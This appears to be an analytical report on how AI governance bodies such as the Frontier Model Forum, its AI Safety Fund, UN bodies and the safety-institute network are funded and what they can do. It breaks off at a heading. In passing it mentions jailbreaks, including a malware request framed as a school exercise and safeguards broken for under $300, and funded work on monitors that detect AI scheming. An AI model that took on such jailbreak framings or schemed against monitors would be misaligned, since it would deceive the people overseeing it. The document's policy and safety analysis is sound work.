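# Funding and implementing capacity of AI governance bodies: who coordinates and who reduces risk directly

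## What it means for a governance body to act or to coordinate

AI governance covers the laws, standards, agreements and working practices meant to steer how companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence. Many kinds of organisation take part. The OECD, a policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, bring governments together. Large AI companies fund their own association, the Frontier Model Forum. Several governments run AI safety institutes, which study and test advanced models but usually have no power to regulate them. Regulators in the European Union enforce the AI Act. Standards committees, charities, and private evaluators and auditors are also involved.

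The organisations said to govern AI do very different work. An official at one may spend the week drafting a statement that forty governments can sign, while an engineer at another tries to get a chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen. Two terms distinguish these kinds of work. A coordination body is an organisation that mainly convenes others, shares information among them or helps them agree on standards. Direct risk reduction is a measure that itself changes what an AI system does, who can use it or whether it is released, or that finds a fault which the developer (the company that builds the model) then fixes.

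That second definition is narrower than the usual one. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) counts any action that lowers the likelihood or impact of a risk as a mitigation. It lists 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks, including training methods, output filters, board structures, whistleblower policies and public documentation. By that standard, almost anything a governance body does could qualify. The paper also finds that writers use the same words for different activities. For example, "red teaming", which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, refers to different actors and methods in different documents. A body that reports doing red teaming may run the attacks, pay someone else to run them, or publish advice on how to do it.

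### The five functions

Most of what governance bodies do falls under five functions.

| Function | What the body does | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Convene | Brings people together and passes information between them | The G7 governments discuss advanced AI in a forum named the Hiroshima Process |
| Set standards | Writes down what good practice is | ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, publish standards for AI |
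| Fund others | Pays outsiders to do safety work | The AI Safety Fund gives grants to independent researchers |
| Test or audit | Examines a model, or a company's practices against stated criteria | The UK AI Security Institute tests models before their developers release them |
| Compel | Orders a change and punishes refusal | Under the EU AI Act, a national authority can order a company to withdraw a banned system |

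Most bodies perform several of these functions, and they need not acquire them in a particular order. A regulator may have the power to compel without having any staff who can test a model, and a small non-profit with no power over anyone may be very good at testing.

### When a grant or a test reduces risk

Only the developer that trains an AI system and the deployer that puts it to use can change the system itself. A bank that adds a chatbot to its website, for example, is a deployer. Everyone else has to work through developers and deployers, which makes funding and testing awkward to classify.

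Suppose a body pays a university team $500,000 to build a filter that recognises requests for help with a biological weapon. If a developer installs the filter, fewer people get that help, and the grant has reduced a risk. If the team publishes a good paper but no company installs the filter, the funder has done the same thing, but the grant has produced knowledge that may prove useful in five years or never.

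A test of an AI model reduces risk directly only if the developer acts on the result. Suppose evaluators find that a model will write working malware when the user presents the request as a school exercise. The developer could retrain the model, block the phrasing or delay the release. If it releases the model on schedule instead, a regulator can still act on the finding and cautious customers can avoid the model, but the flaw remains. A test that finds no problem changes nothing in the model, and it can even do harm if it was too weak to find a fault and the developer releases with more confidence than the evidence supports.

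Convening sometimes reduces risk quickly. For example, an engineer might describe a new attack at a closed meeting, and a competitor's engineer might patch the flaw that night. The body that organised the meeting neither found the flaw nor wrote the patch, but the fix would have come later without the meeting. A legal order also depends on other people, because the company's own staff must carry it out. Unlike with a meeting, though, the company faces a penalty if it refuses.

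Directness therefore comes in degrees. A rough measure is how many decisions other people must still make between a body's work and a changed system, and whether the body can force any of them. A test under a contract that obliges the developer to respond to the findings before release leaves one decision, how to respond, and the contract requires the developer to make it. A published principle changes a system only if a company's policy staff adopt it, its managers fund it and its engineers work out what it means for a particular model, and none of them is obliged to do so.

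### Earlier maps of the same ground

*Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021), which predates most of today's AI governance bodies, describes four types of government institution for AI and shows how a hypothetical European AI agency would look as each. The coordinator synchronises the work of others. The analyser gathers information and draws conclusions from it. The developer writes policy proposals that decision-makers are likely to adopt. The investigator checks whether governments or companies follow the rules. The paper also names an enforcer, such as the European Court of Justice, but does not analyse it. The scheme has no separate type for bodies that fund others to do safety work.

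Stix's account of the coordinator is the most useful part for judging today's bodies. Stix saw three benefits in a coordinator: it provides neutral ground for discussion, reduces duplicated effort, and takes organising work off its members. The weaknesses follow from the same design. A coordinator promotes only what its members have in common, so proposals outside the common position lose support, and countries or groups outside the membership may have to live with choices they had no part in. Members with more resources tend to dominate the common position, and they can sit in several such bodies at once. Each new member adds to the time the group needs to reach an understanding before it acts. A coordinator that takes on too many topics has less capacity for each and reacts slowly, which is a problem in a field where a model can be out of date within a year.

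Stix emphasised the investigator's legal power. An investigator that can demand internal documents and data by law can learn far more than one limited to public information and whatever the organisation under investigation chooses to share. Today's AI safety institutes do not fit this scheme neatly, because they do an investigator's work but depend on developers' goodwill where they have no legal right of access. Stix expected investigators to matter mainly once governments had moved from soft principles to binding rules, but several governments set up testing bodies before adopting such rules.

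Two years later Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, drew up a finer list for the international level. Some of them worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies that any such institution would oversee. They named eight functions in two groups:

- In research and diffusion: support safety research, build consensus on opportunities and risks, develop frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), and spread access to it.
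- In rulemaking and enforcement: set safety norms and standards, help others implement them, monitor compliance, and control inputs such as advanced chips.

They then noted which existing international efforts performed each function. The OECD, the ITU, the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental expert forum) were building consensus. ISO and IEC were writing standards. Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment controlled inputs. They listed no one for the other five functions. This was nearly accurate in 2023, when the British government had only proposed the taskforce that later became its testing institute.

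The same table contains an argument for coordination. Ho and colleagues marked whether each function would help ensure the safe development and use of AI. They answered yes for building consensus, setting standards and supporting their implementation, and maybe for safety research, monitoring and control of inputs. These marks are judgements, and they concern what is worth doing *internationally*, whereas a national regulator might do the monitoring better. Still, they count against the assumption that testing always does more than coordination, since a standard that every leading developer follows can change more systems than a test of one model.

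The obstacles also differ by type of body. Ho and colleagues described four possible institutions and the main obstacles to each. A scientific commission, modelled on the UN's climate panel, would have little settled research to summarise and would be hard to keep free of politics. A standards and monitoring organisation would struggle to keep pace with AI and to persuade states to join. A partnership to share advanced AI with poorer countries might also spread dangerous technology. A joint safety research project might not get enough access to companies' models, and might draw scarce researchers away from the laboratories where they would do the most good. More money would ease some of these problems, but it would not make companies give access to their models or governments join.

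A governance body without police can rely on states to enforce its standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, sets the standard for certification, and states close their airspace to flights from countries that lack it. States might likewise restrict imports of AI from countries that some future body had not certified.

### Implementing capacity and funding power

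A body's implementing capacity is the money, staff, access and authority that let it carry out a measure itself. Money pays for salaries, computing time and grants. Staff must include people who can design a test and interpret its results. Access ranges from products that any customer can buy, to unreleased models, to versions without safety filters and a company's internal records. Authority is a legal or contractual right to demand something and impose consequences for refusal.

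Money, staff, access and legal authority are poor substitutes for one another. A body can turn money into staff only as fast as it can recruit, and money does not buy access if a developer declines to give it. A regulator with a legal right to documents can do little with them if nobody on its staff can interpret them.

Stix argued for technical capacity in particular. An institution that cannot run its own measurements has to ask others what the technology can do, and if it asks the companies, they gain influence over the rules that will bind them. Outside experts help, but the institution still needs employees who know which questions to ask. In international bodies, member states also expect a share of the posts, and a hiring process that satisfies them may not produce the right mix of skills.

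A body's funding power depends on how much money it has, who provides it, how long it is assured, and how freely the body may spend it. A body that relies on fees from the companies it examines has a reason to keep them happy. Stix raised a milder version of this concern about analysts, whose conclusions can shift towards the views of whoever commissions the work, if only because that person frames the question. Year-to-year funding makes it hard to hire specialists who want secure jobs. Earmarked money, which the giver restricts to a stated purpose, may be unusable when a worrying model comes out unexpectedly.

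### An invented budget

A hypothetical testing body with $10 million a year and 25 employees, each costing $250,000 a year including salary, benefits and office, would spend $6.25 million on staff and have $3.75 million left. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in September 2026 that one test campaign had used $220,000 in compute (rented or owned computing time). If every campaign cost the same and all the remaining money went to compute, the body could run 17 campaigns a year for $3.74 million.

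Changing one assumption at a time shows how little slack there is:

- With 35 employees, staff cost $8.75 million and the remainder pays for 5 campaigns.
- With 15 employees, there is compute for 28 campaigns, but about half a person-year for each of them, against one and a half in the original case.
- If donors earmark $2 million of the budget for conferences, 25 people can run 7 campaigns.
- If a campaign costs twice as much, they can run 8.

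The British and American government testing institutes face the same trade-off, though their budgets differ widely. The calculation also leaves out access to models and authority over developers, which have no price. If developers offer only four unreleased models in a year, a body with enough compute for 17 testing campaigns has to spend the remainder on repeat tests of those four or on models already on sale. If the body has no authority to require changes, developers can ignore the findings in all 17 reports.

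### Governing through others

A governance body with little capacity of its own can still get things done if others do them. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) describes one such arrangement, orchestration, in which a governor enlists a third party, the intermediary, which joins voluntarily because the two share a goal. Duncan Snidal, who co-wrote that paper, later joined Ho and colleagues in their paper on international AI institutions.

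In orchestration, the governor cannot give orders, so it finds an organisation that already wants roughly the same thing and offers it support. This support can be material (money, equipment, training) or ideational (guidance, formal approval, a public endorsement). It makes the intermediary stronger and more credible to the people it is trying to influence, and the governor can attach conditions to nudge the intermediary towards the governor's priorities. In delegation, by contrast, the governor grants authority to an agent under something like a contract, watches the agent's performance and can take the authority back.

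*Orchestration* (2015), the opening chapter of *International Organizations as Orchestrators*, places acting and coordinating within a scheme of four modes of governance. The modes differ in whether the governor deals with its target directly and whether it has hard control.

| | Hard control | Soft influence |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on the target | Hierarchy | Collaboration |
| Through a third party | Delegation | Orchestration |

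International organisations tend towards the bottom right, according to the chapter, because states give them ambitious goals but narrow mandates, close supervision, and little money or staff. Abbott and colleagues also point out that opponents who could block a formal grant of authority notice it, but often miss informal support for someone else's project until it is under way. For example, some member states of the World Health Organization wanted to remain the only official source of news about disease outbreaks on their territory. The organisation supported new networks that spread such news over the internet. By the time states took notice, the networks had proved their worth against the SARS epidemic, and the states ratified the arrangement.

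Delegation typically fails because a capable agent does not do the job, as when private water companies signed contracts with cities and then neglected the pipes. Under orchestration, the usual problem is that a willing intermediary is unable to do the job. After the war in Kosovo, foreign donors supported multi-ethnic local groups to promote reconciliation, but all sides despised those groups for being multi-ethnic. Support may also make an intermediary strong enough to pursue its own interests. European governments helped their banks grow into national champions, and once the banks depended less on their home markets, many of them lobbied for European instead of national supervision. An orchestrator has no way to force back an intermediary that changes its mind.

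*The governor's dilemma*, a later work by the same four scholars (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues), generalises the problem as a trade-off between competence and control. A highly capable agent has leverage over whoever relies on it, while tight control keeps an agent from becoming capable.

None of these cases concerns AI, but the same logic largely applies. A small AI body can do more than its own staff could by paying a university laboratory to build tests or by endorsing an independent evaluator. Whether anything then changes depends on whether developers give the intermediary access and listen to it, which neither the body nor the intermediary can force them to do. However, the developers' own staff hold much of the relevant expertise. A body that relies on them is working with the companies whose conduct it hopes to change. In the four-mode scheme, the body is then a collaborator, without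 the independent intermediary that orchestration relies on.

A thin budget can also be deliberate. The case studies in *International Organizations as Orchestrators* broadly confirmed orchestration theory and found that states often welcome orchestration because it gives them some governance without a strong institution. Governments that want a body only to talk can simply withhold the other four functions when they write its mandate.

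### Responsibility is not capacity

Expert opinion strongly supports the view that governance bodies should act. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts, who came from 37 countries, completed all three. The experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing whichever of 24 risks they had expertise in, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily).

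The researchers defined responsibility in terms of obligation (how far an actor should take the lead on a risk), capability (how far it has the specialised skills and resources to address the risk) and causal influence (how far it causes or contributes to the harm). Governance actors received median ratings of 4 to 5 across most risks, the same as developers of general-purpose AI. Members of the public affected by AI received 2 to 3.

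Those high ratings strongly suggest that the experts see a duty to act, but they don't measure capacity, because the experts gave a single number for all three parts, of which capability is only one. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A 5 for governments may mean that they have the means to deal with a risk, or that they have a clear duty to deal with it but lack the means. The experts' written comments lean towards duty. One wrote that it "ultimately falls on them to protect the public" and to enact and enforce regulation. Another described governance actors as the bridge between developers and affected people, there to "broker the relationship". The first expert wanted bodies that compel others to act, while the second seems to have wanted bodies that bring others together, and both views contributed to the same high rating.

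Of the 24 risks it rated, the same panel judged governance failure, meaning rules and oversight that do not keep pace with AI, to be severe. The experts did not judge which remedies would work or how feasible they were, so their ratings do not show whether a particular body could reduce a particular risk with twice the budget. The study also counts everyone who creates or enforces laws, regulations, standards or guidelines as a governance actor, so a voluntary standards committee with three employees and a regulator that can fine a company share one score.

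## The Frontier Model Forum and its AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association for companies that build the most capable AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), its executive director's statement to a US House subcommittee, lists the same six members. The Forum brings its members' experts together, publishes guidance on good practice and manages a grant fund. It does not test models itself and cannot order a company to do anything.

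### Members, board and money

To join the Forum, a company must have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. According to a 2024 version of its *Membership* page, the Forum also asked applicants to publish their risk management guidelines, show that their safety reviews could delay or suspend a release, and support the Forum financially for at least three years. These conditions could lead outside companies to improve their practices, though applicants supply the evidence themselves.

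Fees from member firms fund the Forum, according to its *Our mission* page. It is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations, and has a policy against lobbying. Each voting member appoints one director, according to the Forum's first tax filing, as reproduced by Siviq, a website that publishes data from US tax returns. The board has no outsiders, and most of the six directors named in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) hold policy posts. They include Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy and Meta's director of AI policy.

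The Forum's revenue was $2 million in its first financial year, July 2023 to June 2024, and $3 million in the next. Both totals are consistent with a flat fee of $500,000 per company, paid by four founders in the first year and six members in the second, although the Forum may divide the cost differently. At the $250,000 a person assumed earlier, $3 million would pay for 12 people and leave nothing for computing time.

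The Forum spent $1.03 million in its first year, about half of its revenue, according to the filing on Siviq. Meserole started in October 2023 and the first employee after him in March 2024, so for most of that year the Forum lacked staff more than money. It spent $202,278 on legal fees, about a fifth of the total, and $3,953 on conferences and meetings. The accounts understate the resources behind the Forum's work because its members' security and biology experts help write its guidance while their employers pay their salaries.

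### Guidance on good practice

The Forum has four technical workstreams: biology, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems, and frontier AI frameworks. A frontier AI framework is a policy in which a developer states which capabilities it would treat as dangerous and what safeguards it would then apply. The Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports published between October 2023 and July 2026, on subjects from measuring training compute to outside assessments of developers.

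In the biology workstream, for example, biosafety experts from inside and outside the member companies met regularly, and their discussions fed into three briefs. One sorted the results of biosafety tests into those a developer should publish, those it should disclose only to trusted experts and those it should keep private. Another described an emerging industry consensus on the threshold at which a model's biological abilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. This brief fits Stix's account of coordinators because it records a threshold on which companies were already converging. It can still change practice if a developer writes the threshold into its own framework and its staff then have to test for it.

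The Forum's most recent guidance, published in November 2026, is a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The scale covers only cyberattacks (*Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*). Assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it gives an attacker, how wide a range of tasks it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likened the scale to CVSS, the system that security teams use to score software flaws.

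An episode five months earlier showed the need for such a scale. Anthropic's model Fable came off the market in June 2026. A week later, in *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, Transformer still could not tell whether the jailbreak Amazon had supposedly found was severe, or even a jailbreak at all. Amazon and Anthropic are both members of the Forum, and a common scale would have given them and the government a specific rating to dispute.

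The scale is only a first version, though. The Forum is still checking whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it invited public comments until 21 December 2026. Representatives of five members, all except Meta, praised the scale in the announcement, but none promised to fix a jailbreak above a given score within a given time.

### Sharing information between rivals

Companies that compete for the same customers do not normally tell one another how to break their products. In March 2025 all six members signed a voluntary agreement to do so. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum's announcement, describes a year of work with members' experts and lawyers to define what companies could share and to protect them legally. The agreement covers:

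- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks, corrupted training data and other ways around a model's safeguards.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, with details of the likely attackers and their methods.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, to carry out cyberattacks or to act autonomously.

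The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for information a company receives, all tied to safety or security. A company may, for example, train its model to resist an attack that a rival reported, design a test around it or look for the same weakness in its own systems. It may not use a rival's report to make its product more capable.

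The Forum provides the legal terms and the secure channel, and the engineers at the receiving company decide whether to change anything. The agreement is voluntary, so a member can keep a flaw to itself. The Forum does not describe any duty to fix a flaw after hearing about one.

The evidence that members act comes from the Forum itself. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, its progress update of February 2026, reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance on dual-use prompts, requests that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Three months later it claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not name any flaw that a member had fixed or say how many reports members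 had shared. It is sensible to keep the flaws secret, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers, but a count of reports and fixes would reveal very little.

The Forum's founders gave it a mandate in 2023 to set up channels among companies, governments and others, but in May 2026 the arrangement did not yet include governments. The Forum was still exploring how to share information with them and planned to expand first to other frontier developers. It also argued that taking part in a sharing scheme should not trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less. They probably would, and having no such duty also suits the members. A company can report a flaw to five competitors without telling any public authority, though many developers can also report flaws through voluntary channels with the US government.

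### Protecting models from copying

In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. In adversarial distillation, a competitor trains its own model on a better model's answers, in breach of the terms of service. Detecting it had an obvious commercial benefit, since US officials had estimated that the practice cost American laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

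This work also has a safety argument. Meserole told Congress that distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards, so attackers can use an openly released copy without having to get around them. But the companies would have had a reason to cooperate even if the copies were safe. The case suggests that members support joint work most readily when it protects their revenue as well as the public. By contrast, the Forum has announced no joint commitment to delay a model, and a delay would cost its members sales.

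Even here, the companies held back because they were unsure what antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, allowed them to share. Two months later, Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's members fund outside researchers through the AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023. The fund's size is more than $10 million according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, and $12 million according to the annual report. The money came from the four founding companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the individual donor Jaan Tallinn. Amazon and Meta, which joined the Forum later, are not listed as donors.

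The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, ran the Fund at first. It invited applications for the first round in April 2024, and 12 recipients eventually received $4 million, mainly to develop new ways to test models for dangerous abilities or deception. In *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the Forum announced that the Fund would support only research on deployed versions of models. Grantees could therefore find faults in a model only after its release.

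SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, used its grant from the Fund to build a 322-question test of how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Nemesys Insights used its grant to write about 1,000 prompts for testing whether a model would help with bacterial weapons. The benefit of these tests depends on developers acting on the scores.

In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the Fund. This made the Fund somewhat less independent. Its purpose includes independent testing of frontier models, but the Forum answers to a board of employees of the companies that make those models.

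The second round followed in November 2025, and the Forum announced it in December. The Fund gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that detect scheming, in which an AI agent pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Faculty AI is automating attacks on models' biological safeguards, and Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. The Fund had asked for proposals about a year earlier. Developers can replace a model in that time, so a project designed around one model may have had to start with another.

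The two rounds total about $9.2 million, which leaves at most $2.8 million of the $12 million. The remainder is probably smaller, because the Forum says it has allocated more than $10 million in total. It plans to spend the rest on narrowly scoped projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety research. This money would fund perhaps four to six more grants of the size awarded in 2025.

The Fund's $12 million is a small sum for its members. Google is one of its donors, and *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported that Google's parent company had raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion. At that rate, Alphabet spends $12 million in about half an hour. Members also pay for their own safety research, so the Fund is a better measure of how much they have chosen to spend together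 on independent research than of their total effort.

### The charge that members keep it weak

The Forum's design is one reason to suspect that its members want some governance without a strong institution, as states often did in Abbott and colleagues' case studies. The members' employees make up its whole board, and their fees would cover perhaps a dozen staff. Its mandate covers best practices, safety science and information-sharing, but not checking whether members follow the guidance they helped to write. Meserole's testimony partly supports this reading. He declined to advocate specific policy measures, but told lawmakers that building on existing relationships would work better than "standing up new institutions from scratch".

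The small budget is weak evidence of a motive, however. A body that passes information between six companies needs little more than lawyers, a secure system and a few people whom all six trust, and ten times the budget would not make a company disclose a flaw it preferred to hide. Antitrust law also gives members a reason to keep the Forum's powers narrow, since competitors who agreed to punish one another or hold back products could face legal claims. This concern is more than an excuse, because the companies hesitated to share information about distillation even when sharing would have protected their profits.

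The Forum's defenders also have a good argument that no single company could do this work. Each developer sees the attacks on its own models, and a technique that works against one model may work against another. The first company to suffer an attack has reason to keep quiet, because a rival could exploit the news. Limits on how recipients use a report make sharing safer, and one agreement replaces the 15 that six companies would need if each pair signed its own. Cybersecurity firms routinely exchange data on attacks for similar reasons.

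This argument justifies sharing but does not show that sharing is enough. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research organisation that received one of the Fund's 2025 grants, reported tests of four models' safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber misuse. The safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, but those on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and a model from xAI, which is not a Forum member, were each broken for under $300. Google had signed the sharing agreement 16 months earlier. FAR.AI then proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already used, so better protection was available. The tests cannot show what members had told Google, but they suggest that a company can sign the agreement and still leave a known kind of defence out of its product.

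The members could let the Forum publish how many shared flaws each company had fixed, without describing the flaws. This would take little effort and give attackers almost nothing. If the members refused, that would be much better evidence for the charge than the size of the budget.

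## United Nations bodies and the international network of AI safety institutes

The United Nations convened the largest intergovernmental forum on AI in Geneva in July 2026. Delegations came from more than 160 countries, and every state had an equal seat. The network of AI safety institutes is much smaller, with ten members, and has run joint tests of AI models.

United Nations bodies and the international network of AI safety institutes are both part of multi-level governance, in which international, regional, national and private bodies share one governing task. Governments and companies set up new AI bodies as new worries arose, without an overall plan for dividing the work, so several levels often work on the same problem.

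### Who does what at each level

| Level | Main bodies | What they mostly do |
|---|---|---|
| World | United Nations, OECD, ISO and IEC | Assess evidence, bring governments together, agree principles and write standards |
| Groups of like-minded states | G7, network of AI safety institutes | Agree voluntary codes and test models jointly |
| Region | European Union, Council of Europe, African Union, ASEAN (the association of Southeast Asian states) | The EU enforces a law, the Council of Europe has a binding treaty, the African Union has a strategy and ASEAN has voluntary guidance |
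| Nation | Regulators, AI safety institutes | Regulators enforce rules, and institutes test models |
| Private | Frontier Model Forum, evaluators, charities | Share information, test models and fund research |

Bodies at every level can work on the same risk. If AI models became better at helping people make pathogens, a UN panel could assess the evidence, an ISO committee could standardise the tests, a national institute could run them and the EU could require the developer to respond. Only national governments and the EU could force a company to act.

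UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever have called for a single world body instead, something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that this would be premature. It compares AI governance to the internet, where loose groups of engineers, companies and others agree on technical protocols without a central governor. It also argues that with many forums, one can carry on when another stalls, and duplicated efforts serve as experiments.

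One weakness of the comparison is that a developer that ignores a safety standard can still sell its model, whereas an email provider has a commercial reason to follow the common protocols because it cannot deliver email without them.

### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI's capabilities, benefits and risks. Guterres drew up a shortlist and UN member states appointed the members. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to a UN press release reproduced in EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*. The members serve in a personal capacity, and the co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa.

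The Panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The report covers seven areas, including economic effects, security and human rights. Its main warning, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), is that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but conclusive evidence may arrive too late to act on.

The Panel depends on others for that evidence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report criticises companies for testing their own systems but bases much of its account of AI's capabilities on evidence from developers. Stix foresaw this difficulty for institutions that cannot run their own measurements. The Panel could reduce it by using government institutes' test results, though many of those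 tests also depend on developers' cooperation.

The Panel's known donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy. Their contributions are voluntary, so they can stop giving, whereas UN members owe assessed contributions under a fixed formula. Tucker and colleagues criticised the report for omitting the amounts donated, any conditions attached to them and the Panel members' own interests. They stressed that these omissions are not evidence that donors have influenced the Panel.

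In September 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel was closely connected with donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties do not show that anyone altered a finding. The UN could easily answer much of the criticism by publishing the sums involved and each member's declaration of interests.

Governments could also put pressure on the AI panel. They approve the summary of each report by the UN's climate panel line by line, and Tucker and colleagues could not tell whether the AI panel would face similar filtering. The AI panel also works to a political timetable, because its reports must be ready for an annual meeting of governments.

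### The Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the United Nations, its secretariat combines staff from four existing parts of the UN: the Secretary-General's office, the ITU, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO. The next session will be in New York in May 2027.

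Sources differ on attendance at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports more than 3,000 participants, 163 countries and over 60 ministers. On either count, far more countries took part than in any G7 or OECD discussion.

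The meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh the risks and build their own capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
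- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform".

Nothing on this list obliges a company to change a model or a government to spend money. States also agree less than it appears. According to EJIL: Talk!, the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay said AI should be grounded in human rights law. States also made few suggestions about which forum should stop AI from becoming a threat to peace.

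In consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This affects what the UN could realistically build. Many states would support a programme that helped them use AI, but a programme to test American or Chinese models would have fewer obvious sponsors.

### A global fund for AI capacity

The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, opened discussion of how to pay for AI capacity in poorer countries. Two years later a global fund for this purpose was still only a proposal. On 1 July 2026 Guterres promised to set out ideas for building capacity "soon" (Gokmen, 2026, *UN chief urges countries to push for joint AI rules without delay*). In their summary, the co-chairs then called for sustained investment but did not commit anyone to provide it.

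Private money is the most likely substitute. McNeil (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that the UN's plans rely on large technology companies for infrastructure and expertise, and so could deepen the concentration of power that its own Panel criticised. A fund could avoid some of this if it paid for things that recipients control.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who designed the tests in 12 AI evaluation projects in Africa and who controlled the resources they ran on, such as computing power, data and access to models. Where African researchers designed the tests but outsiders could withdraw the resources, the researchers reached only partial independence. The two projects that reached high independence controlled both the test design and the resources.

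Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation that tests speech recognition, ran one of those two. A charitable grant paid for its computing, and one of its studies needed only about 20 hours on an advanced chip. Twelve projects are too few to prove a general rule, and the researchers acknowledged that their definition of independence partly builds in the link to resources. Still, the case suggests that a fund could support useful testing with modest sums if it gave money for several years and let recipients choose what to test. Giving only credits for companies' cloud services, which expire, would do less good.

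### The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD works with fewer countries than the UN and in more detail. It adopted principles for trustworthy AI in 2019 and revised them in 2024. It also publishes companies' answers to a voluntary questionnaire about how they follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. Outsiders can compare the companies' claims, but the OECD does not inspect the models to verify them.

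The Global Partnership on AI began in 2020 as a separate body and merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024. Both bodies give advice and convene meetings. They can influence a law when a government copies their definitions or principles into it, and the government then enforces that law.

### The network of safety institutes

The network of AI safety institutes works more closely with the technology than the UN bodies do. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are government institutes or offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member.

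Members of the international network of AI safety institutes changed its mandate after meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The new name omits "safety" and describes the work more narrowly, as the science of measuring what AI systems do.

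The network has published three joint tests. The US, UK and Singapore led a pilot in November 2024. In February 2025 members tested models in ten languages and on cybersecurity. The third test, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which are systems that plan a task and use tools such as email to carry it out. The US did not take part in that test. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no later published test.

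### One joint test, step by step

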